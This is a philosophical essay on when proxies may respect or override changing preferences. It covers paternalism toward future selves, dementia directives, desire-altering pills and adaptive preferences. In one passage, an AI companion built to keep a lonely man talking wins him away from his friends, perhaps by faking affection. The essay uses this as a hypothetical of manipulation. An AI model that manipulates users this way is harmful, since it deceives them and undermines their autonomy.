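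Saunders, in *Paternalism, with and without identity*, poses a dilemma. If the present and future selves are different individuals, stopping the present self from harming the future one may be permissible but is not paternalism. If they are the same individual, it is paternalism, but we can't justify it by saying that the selves are distinct. Wilkinson can reply that connectedness comes in degrees, and he himself accepts either description of the interference.

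The comparison with other people is more problematic. Braun (2023), in *Identity-relative paternalism fails to achieve its apparent goal*, objects that Wilkinson's examples show surrogates deciding badly rather than people harming others. The difference matters because a surrogate has a duty to serve the patient. John's husband would fail in that duty if he rolled dice to decide for John, but John was not acting as a surrogate when he rolled them for himself.

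Garstman, de Jong and Bernstein (2023), in *Does identity-relative paternalism prohibit (future) self-sacrifice?*, imagine Beth, who donates a kidney, leaving her later self with only one and some risk of illness. We would stop Beth from taking another person's kidney, so the principle seems to forbid her gift. Wilkinson could answer that Beth, unlike John, has a good reason. But a good reason would not entitle her to take a stranger's kidney, so she must have an authority over her later self that she lacks over strangers.

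Another objection concerns choices that may change a person's values. In *Identity-Relative Paternalism is Internally Incoherent*, Schantz describes an acclaimed oboist who will soon lose her hearing and dexterity and die within a year. A drug would slow the losses but shorten her life by some months. She may take it and come to wish she had spent those months with her family, or refuse it and find them joyless without music. Either way, the self who regrets the choice would have different priorities from the self who made it. Schantz concludes that identity-relative paternalism implies that we should both stop her from taking the drug and stop her from refusing it.

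This doesn't seem to be a real contradiction. If the oboist had to impose one of two comparable harms on another person, we would have no grounds for stopping her from choosing either one, so the principle gives us no reason to interfere. If one harm is clearly worse or more likely, we have more reason to prevent that one. Schantz anticipates this answer and replies that nobody can predict well enough how a major event will change someone's values. That is a serious problem for Jenny's doctors, who must act before the change, but it matters less for John, whose values changed long ago.

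### Dementia and earlier wishes

John would recover his ability to decide if doctors revived him, but many patients with dementia will not recover theirs. An advance directive contains instructions for a person's care in case she can no longer decide for herself. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, who has serious and permanent dementia but seems happy. Suppose she once used an advance directive to refuse treatment for any life-threatening illness she might have after developing dementia, but she now has such an illness and says she wants treatment.

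Dworkin would follow the earlier refusal. As Franklin-Hall (2024) explains in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern whether it succeeds by standards the person thinks it would be wrong to ignore. Margo can still enjoy her days, but she no longer has a view of what would make her life as a whole a good one, so Dworkin relies on the view she last held. He also appeals to autonomy. *The problem of value change* reports his argument that, since we respect a smoker's choice even when the smoker knows it is harmful, such respect can't rest only on the benefits of choosing. He regards Margo as the same person throughout and her earlier decision as still binding.

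Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, thinks a patient's interests depend on what the patient can still care about. Most adults value privacy and dignity, but Dresser denies that these affect the well-being of someone too impaired to care about them. On this view, Margo's surrogate should consider the life Margo has now and the pleasure she takes in it.

A more radical argument is that the directive may bind someone other than the person who signed it. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* discusses this possibility for a Dutch patient, Mrs Cornel. If almost no memories link her to the woman who signed the directive, perhaps that woman no longer exists. But this assumes that identity requires strong direct links, when an overlapping chain of links might be enough. The argument also requires Mrs Cornel to be a different person now, and the same article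 questions whether someone with such severe dementia is a person at all. Patients don't seem to expect dementia to replace them with someone else either. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* observes that people don't fear the diagnosis as they would fear the end of their existence.

Between these positions, Wilkinson suggests treating Margo's earlier wishes like those of a close relative. A surrogate would normally follow them but could override a directive that would clearly harm her now, such as one refusing pain relief.

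Franklin-Hall considers less drastic decisions, in which a surrogate can give some weight to both the patient's former and present values. Ms Bell always wanted certain heirlooms to stay in the family, but since developing dementia she has happily given them to neighbours. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska holds that a patient's present outlook has sole authority over her interests as long as she can still care about things, and Ms Bell cares about making people happy. Franklin-Hall finds it hard to explain why former values should count for nothing while a patient can still care, then suddenly count again when she no longer can.

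Franklin-Hall proposes asking about each lost value separately. If Ms Bell can still understand why she wanted to keep the heirlooms, she is answerable for giving up that wish, and it no longer counts. If she can't, she hasn't revised the wish, and it remains her last authentic judgment about the heirlooms. It can then bear on her interests alongside the pleasure she now takes in giving, though he doesn't claim that this settles what her daughter should do.

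*New VSED Advance Directive* makes a similar argument about directives to withhold food and drink in late dementia. (VSED stands for voluntarily stopping eating and drinking.) A patient who reaches for a drink has not revoked her directive, because she doesn't understand what she would be revoking. That seems right, but she is still thirsty, and her present suffering can outweigh her earlier value even if that value survives.

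In *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves* (2023), Pettigrew warns against treating present desires as defective. He accepts that dementia makes people's beliefs about the effects of their choices less reliable, but not that it makes their values less legitimate. For twenty years he has helped to run a club for adults with cognitive disabilities, whose carers help them find ways to achieve their goals without replacing those goals. The comparison is a good reason to take Ms Bell's generosity seriously, but it doesn't show that her former wish has lapsed, because someone with a lifelong disability may have no earlier, conflicting values to consider.

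### Whose wishes people would follow

Earp, Hannikainen and colleagues (2023) asked people to act as surrogates for a patient with dementia who could no longer make medical decisions. They also asked whether the patient was still their "true self", meaning who they really are deep down. The overwhelming majority of participants who thought so followed the patient's present wishes rather than the advance instructions. The researchers did not ask participants what they would want for themselves.

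A follow-up by Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, filled this gap by analysing answers from 1,445 people in the United States, aged 18 to 51. Each participant considered a future self, a best friend or a stranger called Robin. They first read that this person, who already had cognitive impairments, had an illness that would be fatal without treatment. Participants gave their own or their friend's preference about treatment, while Robin's was assigned at random. After a 30-second time-lapse video, they read that the person was now in their seventies, had Alzheimer's disease and the same kind of illness, and wanted the opposite of what they had wanted before.

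| Person with dementia | Followed a later wish for treatment | Followed a later refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 78% | 64% |
| Best friend | 77% | 63% |
| Participant's own future self | 59% | 54% |

Most participants followed the later wish in every case, but they were more willing to overrule their own future selves than other people. The gap did not depend on whether the patient expressed the later wish mildly or emphatically. Participants were also more likely to think that others remained their true selves than that they themselves would. When the patient now wanted treatment, 75 per cent thought this of the stranger and 51 per cent of themselves.

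Toomey and colleagues suggest that people know their own values better and so notice more readily when a later self departs from them. But participants had chosen their own earlier preference and presumably agreed with it, whereas Robin's was assigned at random. The patients who now wanted treatment were also generally happy, and those who now refused it were depressed, so some participants may have responded to the patient's mood as much as to the wish. The earlier preferences were not in writing, and a signed directive might have carried more weight. Even so, the gap matters for surrogates who are legally expected to choose as the patient would have. If they follow their instincts, they may set aside earlier wishes that the patient would have wanted them to honor.

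### When the proxy causes the change

Dementia changes a person's preferences whatever her proxy decides. Margo's surrogate has to choose how to treat someone the disease has already changed, and following her directive would not restore her old values. But a government that nudges someone into adopting a child helps produce her new values, so it can't dismiss her earlier objection on the grounds that she now has little connection to the person who made it. Otherwise, a proxy could weaken any objection by changing the objector more thoroughly.

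Franklin-Hall's test is still useful here. A new parent can usually remember why she valued evenings with her friends, so if she now cares less about them, she has revised her view and can answer for it. Her proxies should follow her new values in later decisions. But the government nudged her before she revised her view, and it still has to answer the objection she had then.

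## Creating preferences and creating people

A government that nudges someone into adopting a child also helps determine the preferences by which that person will later judge the nudge. Population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes containing different people, deals with choices of a similar form. For example, a couple who decide when to conceive also determine which child they will have.

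### The non-identity problem

Suppose a couple can conceive now or next year. A child conceived now would have a worse life than one conceived next year, though still a life well worth living. They would be different children, because they would grow from different eggs and sperm. If the couple conceive now, their child can't complain that waiting would have been better for her, because then she would never have existed. Yet waiting seems the better choice, as it did in Deborah's case. Explaining how a choice can be wrong when it is worse for nobody is called the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous.

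If we treated selves as separate people, Unhappy Parent would raise the same problem. The disappointed parent rates her life at only 12, but that self could not have had the child-free life rated at 120, because a different self would have lived it. If a rating of 12 means she still mildly favours her life, no self has a complaint, even though adopting was plainly the worse choice.

This puzzle disappears because the same woman exists whichever option she takes. She can say that adopting left her worse off than she would otherwise have been, which the child conceived too early cannot say. Before the decision, she also has friends who would see less of her, promises to keep and projects under way, and she can object to the nudge. A child has none of these before conception, so conceiving a different child takes none of them from her.

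The comparison with creating people holds for the preferences themselves, because some of them will exist only if the proxy chooses a particular option. We need to know whether satisfying those preferences is a reason to choose it. Since the same woman lives either way, we know whose good to compare, but not whether her good includes getting what the proxy has made her want.

Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. The essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* defends a parallel view about preferences. On this view, we should satisfy the preferences people have, but we have no reason to create satisfied preferences for their own sake. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, calls this view reactive and contrasts it with the proactive view that a person benefits from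 acquiring new desires that are then satisfied.

### The addict and the red tree

Parfit's best-known case against the proactive view is in *Reasons and Persons*. Someone injects you with an addictive drug, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire becomes painful only if you don't satisfy it within an hour, and you have a free supply for life. The injections give you no pleasure, and you otherwise live as before. You always regret becoming an addict, but the regret is weaker than the craving.

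It is hard to see how the person with the syringe has done you any good, but a theory that adds up satisfied desires and subtracts frustrated ones can imply that they have. Suppose the craving has a strength of 10 each morning and the wish to be free of the addiction has a strength of 3. Under the theory, each day is then a gain of 7, or 2,555 over a year.

Parfit's solution was to count only preferences about one's life as a whole, or about some substantial part of it. (Local utilities already measure preferences of this kind.) Before and after the injection, you prefer the life without the addiction, so the injection makes your life worse. The solution works because you never come to approve of the addiction. It wouldn't help with a drug that also made you glad to be an addict.

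Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, rejects the proactive view more completely. He argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having that preference. He calls this antifrustrationism. In one of his examples, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. Kate now has one more satisfied preference, but we don't seem to have done anything for her. If only frustration matters, the injection harms the addict, because his satisfied cravings add nothing and his regret counts against it.

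The example is less persuasive if Kate enjoys looking at the tree. A diner who takes a pill that makes him love lemon sorbet, and then eats the sorbet, seems to gain something. Fehige can explain this without counting the new preference, since the diner already wanted to enjoy his meal and the pill helped him do so. That explanation doesn't work for someone who has no such prior wish, as in severe depression.

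### Getting what one prefers or preferring what one gets

If creating satisfied desires benefits people, we can improve someone's life by changing her desires to suit the world as well as by changing the world to suit her desires. In *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, Dorsey (2018) asks whether prudence should be neutral between the two. His example is Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and needs only to complete one last set of tests. She could instead take a pill that would permanently make her prefer to remain a pilot. Suppose the new desire would be as strong as the old one and as fully satisfied. On a theory that measures her good by satisfied desires, the two futures are equally good for her, but Dorsey thinks settling for the pill would be imprudent.

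He separates how well off Faith would be from what she has reason to do. Her reasons come from things that count as good for her whichever option she takes. Becoming an astronaut is one of these, since she already wants it. She would want to remain a pilot only if she took the pill, and an action can't supply the reason for doing it, so that desire gives her no reason to take the pill. She therefore has no prudential reason for or against taking the pill itself, but she does have one against missing the chance to become an astronaut.

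Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change Your Desires ...*, doubts the verdict on Faith. He thinks three features of the case distort our judgement: people dislike mind-altering pills, Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for years, and being an astronaut looks like the greater achievement. He removes all three in the case of Riesen, who must paint his house white or grey. Riesen prefers white, but if he thought about it a little longer he would come to prefer grey, and he would always be glad of whichever colour he chose. Dorsey's reasoning implies that Riesen should choose white at once, but Heathwood thinks it doesn't matter what he does.

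This seems right about Riesen, but he has very little at stake. Even if a faint preference for white paint lacks authority, a lifelong ambition may still have it. Dorsey anticipates something like this. He doubts that a whim the person would as happily lose as satisfy represents her values well enough to bear on her good. He also notes that one could hold that total well-being provides weak reasons, which would justify the pill when only a whim counts against it.

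Heathwood's other case is harder to answer. Steven has major depression, and either of two drugs would cure him completely. Drug C would also make him prefer cold weather, and Drug W would make him prefer warm weather. He will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, which is cold. At present he doesn't care about the weather or about whether he will later like it. He should obviously take Drug C. But he would prefer cold weather only if he took that drug, so a rule that ignores preferences created by the choice can't explain why he should take it.

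Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, also argues that people can have reason to change what they want. One of his examples is a man who badly wants to be taller but can't change his height. He would be better off if he wanted to be exactly as tall as he is. That is plausible, but Fehige could agree, because losing the old wish would relieve the same frustration. In another example, someone who has never eaten Burmese food would love it if she tried it. But she may only be learning how it tastes, as with durian.

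Yu nevertheless agrees that Faith should become an astronaut. He argues that the case description omits desires she probably has, such as to keep the ambitions central to her identity, to live a meaningful life and not to have her psychology altered artificially. The pill would frustrate these desires, so the two futures would not be equally good. Most people do have such desires, and a proxy should look for them before assuming that replacing a preference is harmless. But the objection to the pill then depends on how strong the desires are. If the pill created a strong enough new desire, that desire could still outweigh everything Faith wants now, including her wish not to take the pill.

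### Four rules for one pill

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined facing such a pill himself. He is married to Sam, loves his family and friends, and is devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a version in which the pill would make him want only to read about science. He would leave everyone he loves and spend his days reading, and although he is already happy, he would be more satisfied.

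To compare rules a proxy might follow, suppose a man has a single preference, to share his life with the people he loves. It has a strength of 10, of which 6 is satisfied and 4 is frustrated. A reading pill would replace it with a desire to read that has a strength of 15 and would be fully satisfied. A blank pill would remove the preference without replacing it. For now, we assume that a preference he has lost no longer counts, except under the rule that gives priority to existing preferences.

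| Rule | No pill | Reading pill | Blank pill | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most total satisfaction | 6 | 15 | 0 | Reading pill |
| Highest average satisfaction per preference | 6 | 15 | Undefined | Reading pill |
| Least frustration | 4 | 0 | 0 | Either pill |
| Priority for existing preferences | 6 | 0 | 0 | No pill |

The total rule makes the man's attachments replaceable. However much he loves Sam, a strong enough desire to read would outweigh that love, and so would a strong enough desire to count blades of grass. John Rawls objected that such theories treat us as "bare persons", ready to give up any loyalty for greater overall satisfaction. The essay compares this to a familiar problem in population ethics, that utilitarianism seems to allow killing a happy person and replacing her with a happier one. The pill is less extreme because the man survives it, but in both cases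 a gain that exists only because of the replacement outweighs what the replacement destroyed.

A utilitarian can reply that governments should never force such pills on anyone, because overriding consent undermines trust and usually turns out badly. Those are good practical reasons, but the view still implies that the pill would be better for him, and that if somebody slipped it into his coffee and nobody else suffered, a friend who cared only about his good should be pleased. Arneson thought that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for his sake. This avoids the implication but, as the essay points out, seems to leave us with no reason, for the man's sake, to prevent the accident.

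The average and total rules give the same result here because the old life and the reading life each contain at most one preference. Suppose a woman loves her work and also likes gardening. Both preferences are fully satisfied, at 15 and 5, so the total is 20 and the average is 10. If a proxy gave her a pill that removed her liking for gardening, the total would fall to 15 but the average would rise to 15. Under the average rule, the proxy should therefore take away a harmless pleasure because she cares more about her work.

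Minimising frustration has a worse result, since having no desires counts as ideal. The blank pill ties with the reading pill and ranks above the man's present life. It would still rank above that life if his preference had a strength of 100 and were satisfied to a level of 99. The same reasoning seems to imply that almost everyone would be better off in a permanent, painless coma.

Defenders have a partial answer. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, points out that antifrustrationism can count an early death as bad when it frustrates someone's preferences or ruins her life's projects. Similarly, the man's wish to share his life with Sam might count as frustrated even after he has lost it. Either pill would then leave a frustration of 10, compared with 4 if he took neither, so taking neither would be better under the rule. The result therefore depends on whether an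 abandoned preference still counts, which was also the difficulty in the case of the man who once wanted to be a poet. The answer also doesn't protect an infant, who has formed no such wishes and whom a proxy could raise to want as little as possible.

Giving priority to existing preferences protects the man's attachments most directly. The essay supports this approach with the idea that we should treat others as they would have us treat them. If a proxy forces the reading pill on the man, he objects at the time, although he approves later. If the proxy leaves him alone, he never comes to approve, so there is no approval to ignore.

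This doesn't allow people to neglect their own futures, because a sensible version of the rule counts existing preferences and those that will exist whichever option the proxy takes, such as Fernando's later wishes about his pension. It excludes only preferences whose existence depends on the choice, such as the man's desire to read.

But that exclusion also keeps the rule from helping Steven, since both of his possible preferences about the weather depend on the choice. The rule gives Stevie's parents little help either, because most of what he will care about depends on how they raise him. Under the rule, the person in Happy Parent should stay child-free however much she would come to love her child. Dietz examines several formulations of the reactive view in general and concludes that all of them have significant drawbacks.

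A compromise would let new preferences count only if the overall gain were large enough. The reading pill increases satisfaction by 9, so a threshold of 5 would permit it and a threshold of 10 would not. The essay rejects this compromise because a large enough gain could still override everything the man cares about. Any particular threshold would also need a justification. But the compromise does fit the difference between Riesen and Faith, since replacing a trivial preference would require a much smaller gain than replacing an ambition.

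### Lives with different numbers of selves

Averaging also causes trouble when we combine the views of selves rather than the satisfaction of preferences. In his paper on nudging, Pettigrew requires the weights given to the selves in each life to add up to 1. He admits that this requirement becomes strong and possibly implausible when possible lives contain different numbers of selves. His reason is the same one many philosophers have for rejecting average utilitarianism, the view that the best population is the one with the highest average well-being. On that view, adding a happy person makes things worse if she is less happy than the average.

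Suppose a surrogate must decide whether a patient should have a treatment that would give her another decade of life. We count each decade as one self, and she has lived for five. All five selves rate her life at 10 whether or not it includes the extra decade. Her health would be poorer in that decade and she would rate her life at 4, but she would still be glad to be alive. With equal weights, the two lives score:

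- Without treatment: (5 × 10) ÷ 5 = 10
- With treatment: (5 × 10 + 4) ÷ 6 = 9

The surrogate should therefore refuse the treatment, although none of her selves would rather she died. Giving the earlier selves more weight doesn't solve the problem, because if the sixth self has weight $w$, the longer life scores 10 − 6$w$, which is below 10 for any weight above zero. The longer life could score above 10 if the earlier selves rated it more highly, but with equal weights they would have to rate it above 11.2.

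Adding up the ratings instead of averaging them gives 50 without treatment and 54 with it, which seems the right result. But totals require a meaningful zero. If we add a constant $c$ to every rating in a life with $n$ selves, the total changes by $nc$:

$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (U_i + c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i + nc$

Moving the zero therefore changes the total more for a life with more selves. If we subtract 5 from every rating, the totals become 25 without treatment and 24 with it, which reverses their ranking. The averages become 5 and 4, but their ranking stays the same. So anyone who adds up utilities needs a fixed zero, such as Bykvist's neutral point.

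Totals also depend on how we count selves. Suppose a new self begins whenever someone's values change. A woman with constant values who rates her life at 20 then has a total of 20, while a woman whose values change once and who rates her life at 12 throughout has two selves at 12 each, for a total of 24. A proxy could therefore raise someone's total by changing her values more often. Counting selves by equal lengths of time avoids this, because the number of selves then differs only when one life is longer than another. The problem doesn't affect the two adoption cases, because Pettigrew assumes that both lives contain the same number of selves.

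### Creating frustrated preferences

Many people believe we have a strong reason not to conceive a child who would be miserable, but no comparable reason to conceive one who would be happy. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* explains that many views supporting the asymmetry hold that thwarting existing interests makes the world worse, but that creating new interests and satisfying them does not make it better. A similar asymmetry for preferences would give a proxy a reason not to create a desire that will be frustrated, but no reason to create one that will be satisfied.

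This explains Steven's choice. Drug W would leave him wanting warm weather in Fargo for the rest of his life, which counts against it. Drug C would give him a preference that the local climate satisfies, which counts neither for nor against it. So he should take Drug C, even though neither preference exists yet. The asymmetry also counts against the reading pill, as long as we still give priority to the man's existing attachments.

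However, life frustrates nearly every preference to some extent. Suppose piano lessons would give a child a love of music that would bring her 95 units of satisfaction and 5 of frustration. If only the frustration counts, the lessons harm her, and so does teaching her to care about almost anything else. Defenders can avoid this by letting the satisfaction of a new preference cancel its frustration, which makes the love of music neutral overall.

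Even with this correction, the asymmetry gives us no reason to prefer one good upbringing to another. If a child's life would satisfy her preferences to 20 after one upbringing and to 90 after another, creating either set of preferences counts as neutral, although the second upbringing seems much better for her. The same gap appears in the non-identity problem, since being neutral about creating happy people doesn't explain why the couple should wait for the child who would have the better life. We could add that if someone will acquire new preferences whatever we do, we should choose the option that leaves her better off. Bykvist's diagonal rule compares options in this way.

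The addition matters for adults too. In Unhappy Parent, adopting goes against no existing preference and, if the parent still mildly favours her life afterwards, creates none that is frustrated overall. The asymmetry alone gives a proxy no reason to discourage her, although she will value her life at 12 when she could have valued it at 120. But if the proxy compares those ratings, it is hard to ignore the same comparison in Happy Parent, where it favours adoption against her present wishes. A defender could count only losses, treating the fall from 120 to 12 as a reason against adopting but not the rise from 12 to 128 as a reason for it. That would match the common judgement that neither nudge is legitimate, but it would give a gain of 116 no weight against a present preference of 4.

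## Acceptable and unacceptable causes of preference change

Someone might adopt because she spent a year helping with her friends' children and loved it, or because her government wore her down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) describes such a campaign, in which the parent is glad of it even after she learns how it worked. The numbers in Happy Parent could be the same in both cases. If the campaign is still objectionable, the reason must be how it changed her preferences.

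An argument can change a person's preferences by giving her considerations that she can weigh and reject. Education also gives considerations, but often to someone too young to weigh them. Experience can teach her what something is like and, if it is transformative in Paul's sense, also change what she wants. Habituation works by repetition, as in Aneri's police career. Hardship can take away an option for so long that she stops wanting it. Deception gives her false beliefs, and a preference that rests only on a false belief should disappear when she learns the truth. But a lie can also lead her into an experience that changes her permanently. A drug or an operation can change her preferences directly, without involving her beliefs.

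We can't simply approve of some of these causes and condemn the rest. A drug that cures depression may alter preferences directly, and most people would welcome it. A school can indoctrinate its pupils, and a skilled arguer can leave out inconvenient facts. Adaptation to hardship is a useful case for finding a better criterion, because it can happen without anyone intending it.

### Sour grapes

Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. The fox has learned only that he can't have the grapes. Elster thought such adaptive preferences were defective in rationality and autonomy. He had no similar objection to character planning, in which a person recognises that her options are limited and deliberately cultivates wants she can satisfy.

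Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that the two processes differ but thinks Elster fails to explain how. Elster sometimes contrasts unconscious changes with conscious ones, but a preference for sleep also arises unconsciously at the end of the day, and nobody thinks this threatens our autonomy. Elster also treats autonomy as whatever is left once we exclude desires produced by sour grapes and similar mechanisms. If that is all autonomy is, we can't use it to explain what is wrong with sour grapes.

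It is also easy to mistake other choices for adaptive preferences. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) describes a teenager whose first choice of career is composer, followed by philosopher and then lawyer. She discovers that she lacks the talent for music and chooses philosophy. She always preferred philosophy to law, so only her plans have changed. Her preference would be adaptive in an interesting sense only if she persuaded herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could write great music. Similarly, a fox's preference isn't adaptive if it could get the grapes but decides they aren't worth the climb.

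Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He distinguishes them from the bad ones by the person's own reflection, not by whether the preference adapted. If the teenager really does come to prefer philosophy to music and, after thinking hard about both, can explain what she finds in philosophy, the disappointment that led her there doesn't seem to count against her preference. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* defends part of Elster's suspicion, arguing that some people reason badly by changing the meaning of the reasons behind their new preference. The teenager would be doing this if she had always wanted a creative career and now decided that only philosophy was truly creative.

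Bruckner's defence concerns whether the new preference is rational. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, asks whether it is good for the person who has it, and argues that the answer depends on when we ask. Suppose a young woman can stay in a community that expects wives to obey their husbands, or leave to study. If she stays, she will come to value obedience and rate her life at 30 (the numbers here are made up). If she leaves, she will come to value independence and rate her life at 80. But once she has adapted to staying, she would rate an independent life at only 10.

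The obedient life is better for the woman who has already adapted, by 30 to 10. But before she adapted, she had reason to choose the life she would have rated at 80. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on the most widely defended theories of well-being. A proxy can therefore condemn the restrictions that kept her from studying without concluding that her present preferences don't matter. The argument also implies that adaptation is much less troubling when no better alternative was available.

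### Endorsement by meta-preferences

We can test possible criteria on four cases:

- Brenda, the atheist whom Michelangelo's *Pietà* converted, this time survives and joins a church.
- A man enters treatment that will remove his craving for heroin.
- A runner loses the use of her legs in an accident and, after some years, no longer wishes she could run.
- A lonely man talks every evening to an AI companion designed to keep him talking, and comes to prefer it to his friends.

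By one criterion, a change is acceptable if the person's meta-preferences endorse it beforehand. The man who hates his craving for heroin wants to lose it, so his treatment passes. The lonely man never wanted to lose interest in his friends, so the companion's influence fails. Before her accident, the runner wanted to keep loving running, but she might also have wanted to stop missing it if she could never run again. Her adaptation passes if we judge it by the second wish. Brenda's conversion fails if she valued being an atheist.

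In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve gives a strong argument for taking meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own values, seriously. Being committed to something usually includes wanting to stay committed to it. A loving partner, for example, wants to share his life with someone and also tries to keep that desire alive. Someone without meta-preferences would have no commitments of this kind.

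But meta-preferences change too. Voorhoeve imagines a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and acquire a banker's values. Voorhoeve scores each combination of career and values from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), according to a given outlook. As an artist, the man rates his present life at 0.8 and life as a contented banker at 0.3, because he thinks a life devoted to art is superior. If he became that banker, he would rate his life at 1 and be glad to have a banker's values. His meta-preferences would therefore reverse along with his tastes, which is clear even without a common scale for the two outlooks.

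If we use the artist's meta-preferences throughout, we judge the banker by values he no longer holds. Using the meta-preferences he has at each time ignores the artist's interest in what he becomes. Voorhoeve thinks compromises have both faults. Suppose the man spends thirty years as an artist and then ten as a banker, and we weight each outlook by how long he holds it. Evening classes to revive his taste for art would then count as good for him when he is a banker, though he sees no value in them.

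The criterion has a similar problem with gradual changes. Suppose the lonely man wants to see friends five evenings a week and would accept a change that reduced this to four, but no further. Once the companion has made that change, he may be just as willing to go down to three. If this continues, he will end up not wanting to see his friends at all, having accepted every step of a change he would have rejected as a whole at the start. Asking only about the whole change would prevent this, but it would also give his original self a permanent veto over what he later becomes.

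Colburn discusses a counterexample from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman about where meta-preferences come from. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband strongly prefers not to wash the dishes, but she also has a strong meta-preference not to have such disobedient preferences. Training her to enjoy washing up would satisfy her meta-preference but make her less autonomous.

A defender can reply that only meta-preferences with an acceptable origin should count. This would exclude hers if they came from indoctrination, but we would then need another way to tell which origins are acceptable.

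### A process that respects reasoning and autonomy

Colburn supplies one in repairing Elster's theory. He takes autonomy to be deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. A person decides for herself if she would judge her commitments valuable on reflection, and if nothing interferes with that reflection in a way that makes the judgement less her own. A preference fails the second condition if its explanation is covert, meaning that it explains the preference only while she doesn't know about it.

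Colburn takes an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, and in the interval the audience want some. They think they want it because ice cream is nice. If they learned about the adverts, they might still want it because it is nice, or they might reject the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, they would no longer have a sincere preference that only the adverts explain.

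This explains why we sometimes stop taking people's word about their own values. If someone plays the harp because she thinks playing it well is worthwhile, anyone else explaining her commitment will mention that reason. But the reasons the cinema audience would give for wanting ice cream aren't part of the true explanation. The same idea distinguishes sour grapes from character planning. The fox can fool himself about the grapes' taste only if he doesn't know that he stopped wanting them because they were out of reach, whereas a character planner knows exactly why she is changing.

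The runner's case then depends on how she adapted. She might have accepted that she couldn't run and looked for something else to love, or she might have convinced herself that running was always tedious. We can't tell which from her contentment alone. Enoch cites findings, reported by the philosopher Peter Railton, about people with permanent colostomies, who wear a bag because surgeons have rerouted the bowel. They can be happier than they expected, and happier than patients whose colostomies are temporary, yet still prefer a life without one. These people have adapted to their condition without changing their preferences about it.

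Brenda passes if she can describe what moved her in the sculpture. If a sect had brainwashed her, the true explanation of her faith would differ from the one she gave, and she would fail. The AI companion fails if it wins the lonely man over by faking affection, which works only while he believes the affection is real. If it persuaded him with arguments he could inspect, he would have less to complain about.

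The heroin treatment passes because the medicine works whether or not the patient knows how. Rawls's imaginary shock therapy would also pass, since the psychiatrist could explain it in full and then carry it out by force, so openness isn't enough. Colburn claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence, and a defender can add that a method which bypasses someone's reasoning also needs her consent. This would allow the treatment and forbid the forced therapy.

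Adding consent raises a question of timing, because people give it before they change. Pettigrew asks when a person must endorse her preferences for them to count as autonomous. Requiring her to endorse them while she has them would make a contented addict autonomous, while requiring her to endorse them earlier would mean that many new parents are not. A related problem arises when a gambler asks a casino to stop him after a certain point. By then he wants to keep playing, and the casino prevents him. This restricts his autonomy if autonomy belongs to each self, but if it belongs to the whole person, he may be governing himself. Pettigrew leaves these problems open.

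Part of the answer is how long the new preference lasts. Pettigrew observes that we side more readily with the earlier self in cases of temptation, where the preference soon changes back. The gambler will probably be grateful tomorrow morning if we side with the earlier self. Brenda will not return to atheism, so her friends could not hold her to it for the sake of a later self. How long a preference lasts doesn't settle what to do about an addict who never wants to stop.

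It may also matter whether other people acted unjustly. Enoch thinks autonomy includes both living by one's own deep commitments and having the last word about one's life. He argues that preferences have an autonomy deficit when injustice helped cause them. This deficit affects how much the preferences bear on the person's well-being and how strong a reason others have not to interfere. His examples include a woman in a highly conservative society who starves herself so that her husband can eat more than he needs. On this view, the runner's new preferences have no such deficit if nobody wronged her, even though she had no say in the accident.

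Proxies could easily abuse this idea by dismissing whatever an oppressed person says she wants. Enoch warns that she may be choosing the best of several bad options. Taking that option away while leaving the injustice in place would make her worse off.

### Approval after ideal reflection

A third criterion is whether the person would approve of the change after reflecting on it under ideal conditions. Voorhoeve takes an account of these conditions from Arneson, who wanted to measure welfare by the preferences people would have after deliberating at length and calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) made a similar proposal for AI, called coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

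The criterion lets a proxy correct a person's mistakes without replacing her values with someone else's or assuming that obedience or heroin is bad. Friedman's obedient wife might reject her meta-preference if she fully understood how her upbringing had instilled it. The lonely man might be angry if he learned how the companion's designers had kept him talking. A man who says he is content to be a heroin addict might think differently if he could clearly compare life with and without the addiction.

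But the outcome of reflection can depend on where it starts. Voorhoeve stipulates that his artist and banker have already deliberated ideally, and they still disagree about which life is better. The order of a person's experiences can matter too. Suppose Brenda's attitude to faith starts at a score of 0. A month in a convent would raise her score by 4, and a course on the history of religion would halve any positive score and then subtract 3. She would end at −1 if she went to the convent first and at 1 if she took the course first.

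| Order | Start | After the first experience | After the second experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convent, then course | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Course, then convent | 0 | −3 | 1 |

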